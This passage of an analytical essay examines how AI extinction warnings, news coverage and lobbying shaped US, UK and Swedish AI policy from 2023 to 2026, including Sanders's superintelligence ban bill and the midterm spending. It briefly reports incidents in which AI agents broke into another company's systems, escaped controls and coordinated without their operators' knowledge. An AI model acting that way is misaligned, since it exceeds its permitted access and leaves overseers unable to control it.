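Bengio and Russell, who both signed the pause letter, testified to the US Senate that year. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the 16 participants Leach counted came from the technology industry, though the paper elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21.

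The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away," a timeline as short as any in the headlines. Yet he said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI development to a gold rush without law enforcers. His colleague Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle.

Leach traces this fatalism to the industry, whose witnesses repeatedly described AI as unstoppable, beneficial and essential to American leadership. Senators repeated these ideas, sometimes more confidently than the executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." But a transcript can't show where a senator got an idea, and Blumenthal could have concluded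 that a pause was unlikely from the number of companies competing to develop AI.

The warnings also reached other senators. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 review of what experts and officials in both countries had said, quotes one who cited Geoffrey Hinton's fears about the end of humanity and said, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." In 2024 a bipartisan group led by the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted an analysis of how likely AGI was and how great its risks would be, and wanted to base policy on the results. Four other senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed a framework to guard against AI that could help people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, but neither plan became law.

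### Sweden, where politicians stayed out of it

If alarmed coverage were enough to influence politicians, we would expect them to start discussing extinction wherever newspapers did. Sweden is a useful place to test this because Max Tegmark, who started the pause letter, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert.

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues found 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Three academics read them and recorded whether risk was part of the main argument. Eleven articles were about long-term or existential risk, 31 were about nearer risks and 32 weren't about risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the articles, none of which raised long-term risk. Even among academics, only a few enthusiasts raised it, and one person wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians.

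Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate and that politicians had yet to take it up. They counted opinion articles, so they would have missed anything ministers were doing in private. Sweden's AI rules came from the European Union, whose AI Act limits uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission proposed that law in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the coverage of 2023 could have changed its details but not started it.

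### Why interest faded, and what lasted

By early 2025 the leaders who had acted in 2023 had left office. That January, Britain's new Labour government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presented AI as a source of economic growth. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) describes Labour's early statements on AI as both bullish and deferential. Also in January, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked Biden's executive order.

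The companies changed their positions too. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, points out that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and 15 months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Clifford had predicted a storm for 2024, but the year brought more capable models and no disaster, and it's hard to keep a government's attention on a danger that hasn't arrived. Noah Wilson, who complained around this time that the media had stopped covering extinction, wanted more coverage to put pressure on governments. But newsrooms may have lost interest partly because governments had stopped holding summits about it.

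The institutions that governments set up lasted longer than the attention to AI's dangers. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government set up to test models, was still looking for current and future dangers in January 2025, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The next month ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The scientific report commissioned at the Bletchley summit also continued after the mood changed. Unlike the Bletchley declaration, which was only a signed statement, both had staff, a budget and work to do.

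Some officials in Washington came to see the warnings as the problem. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed AI's unpopularity on a "doomer industrial complex" with wealthy funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders "across the political spectrum" recognise.

### The employees' letter and the Sanders bill

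In July 2026, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By September, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted federal action.

On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. He opened the announcement with messages the OpenAI agents had sent each other, such as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he also quoted the employees' letter and Dario Amodei. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office said the bill was necessary because systems from OpenAI, Anthropic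 and Meta had escaped controls or got into other computers.

Sanders could quote AI systems, whereas politicians in 2023 could only quote people who were worried. But NDTV notes that he was "again" calling for a pause, so he held that position before he had this evidence.

The bill itself, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September, would:

- ban superintelligence permanently
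- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules
- let courts dissolve companies that broke the law and imprison individuals for up to 20 years
- make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could matter as much as its penalties. According to a summary quoted by MeriTalk, the bill covers AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call an AI that only matches humans AGI, so a law with that wording would ban AGI too. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance or could destroy or disempower humanity.

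Sanders compared AI to a cliff rather than an asteroid, saying that people racing towards one should hit the brakes. He also said scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat, which overstates how far they agree. Some AI industry staff supported him. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It also reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans.

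### Trump's answer

Trump had access to the same news but rejected a slowdown, even though Amodei, Altman and Musk had all asked for more caution.

Trump still felt the need to do something. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the Associated Press headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* is a fair summary. A few days earlier the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither government agreed to slow AI development.

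### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November after two networks of super PACs had fought over AI in the election, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Super PACs are funds that can spend unlimited money on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
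|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic, Amodei and others concerned with AI safety | The investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The industry's side did much better if judged only by wins, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. Most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Among these, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

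Spending didn't guarantee the other side a win either. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary, but he lost to an opponent who benefited from $8 million in spending by Leading the Future.

The AI industry seems to have noticed the public mood. Sledge (2026), who tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs changed tactics when they met a backlash in both parties. According to a summary of the analysis in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two biggest networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

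*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes AI's influence on key races to anger about data centres, so the result should not be read as a vote against extinction. Successful Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin also campaigned on data centres, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second figure does not prove that AI had become a leading issue, because the question named the issue and combined two subjects. HR NEWS reports that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

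Casar called the results the "early tremor" of a bigger earthquake and said the new House majority must protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires." Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas. The new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't ban superintelligence on its own. Sanders's bill expires when the old Congress ends in January 2027. If he reintroduces it and it passes, Trump can veto it.

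### Coverage, incidents, lobbying or China?

Comparing the two periods helps to separate the explanations. In 2023 no AI had broken into a company, so incidents can't explain the Bletchley summit. Warnings and ChatGPT itself must have mattered more. In 2026 there were incidents, and Sanders and his office cited them as reasons for the bill. But they also had warnings to cite, so we can't tell from his case how much action the incidents alone would have produced.

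The incidents did not persuade everyone. Sanders and Trump both had access to reports that a thousand agents had coordinated without their operators' knowledge, but Sanders proposed a ban while Trump promised not to slow down.

Private influence is harder to trace because much of it leaves no public record. Three chief executives met Sunak before any newspaper reported the extinction statement. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, effective altruists were "dominating" the debate in Washington by early 2024. Their movement tries to do the most good with its money and has wealthy backers in technology. That March, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* pointed to a report for the State Department that compared AI to nuclear weapons and suggested prison for unauthorised development. Both articles are hostile, and "infiltrated" is a loaded word for advising a government.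 But the State Department report shows that an idea can reach officials through a consultant. Sanders's bill, two and a half years later, contains a similar penalty, though this doesn't prove he took it from the report.

Lobbyists and journalists also help each other. An adviser can get a meeting with a minister more easily when AI is on the front page, and the meeting then becomes news. Lobbying and press coverage probably both contributed to the Bletchley summit, which is why nobody has been able to determine how much credit the letter or the executives deserve. A better test would need officials' diaries and emails, to show whether a minister first asked for a briefing before or after a burst of headlines.

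Competition with China mostly explains what governments refused to do. Worry about it gave senators in 2023 and Trump in 2026 a reason to reject a pause. China still signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the United States and China still agreed to a dialogue, because neither country falls behind by talking.

The coverage probably mattered most in getting AI onto the political agenda, as agenda-setting theory predicts. It had much less influence on which policies governments chose. Blumenthal believed that superhuman AI could be close and still thought a pause was impossible, so more alarming coverage would hardly have changed his vote.

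### Did the warnings push policy in the wrong direction?

The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 fears about extinction often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control of AI, and drew officials away from passing new rules and enforcing existing laws. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill reports similar complaints before the Bletchley summit about its "doom-laden focus," along with criticism of its narrow guest list, though Gill thought Sunak deserved credit for trying. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had made a similar objection in their reply to the pause letter, asking for attention to concrete short-term problems such as biased systems and lost jobs.

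The usual reply is that most of the rules governments have enacted concern nearer harms. The EU's AI Act is mainly about how people use AI now. Two of the six Senate hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. Even the Bletchley agenda included discrimination and misinformation, and Clifford told MPs that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk. The election sent to Congress two state legislators whose laws illustrate both kinds of rule. Manny Rutinel's Colorado law, as passed in 2024, was about discrimination by automated decisions, while Scott Wiener's California law requires the biggest developers to explain how they will prevent catastrophes.

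This is a good answer to the claim that fear of extinction has taken over lawmaking. It doesn't fully answer AI Now, whose complaint includes laws that officials failed to enforce and bills they never wrote. Nobody can count those, and we don't know what ministers would have done with the weeks they spent on the Bletchley summit.

The other charge is that the warnings serve large companies. Spending on the midterms counts against a simple version of this charge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a network that opposes strict safety rules, which he would have had little reason to do if those rules helped big firms. But Anthropic spent money on the other side, and it may well expect to cope with regulation better than its rivals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that companies in most industries push to regulate themselves,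 so extinction talk need not be the reason AI companies do it.

The White House accord is the critics' best example. After months of warnings about superintelligence, AI companies promised to police themselves. But several of their leaders had asked Congress for binding rules that same month, and it was Trump who didn't want them.
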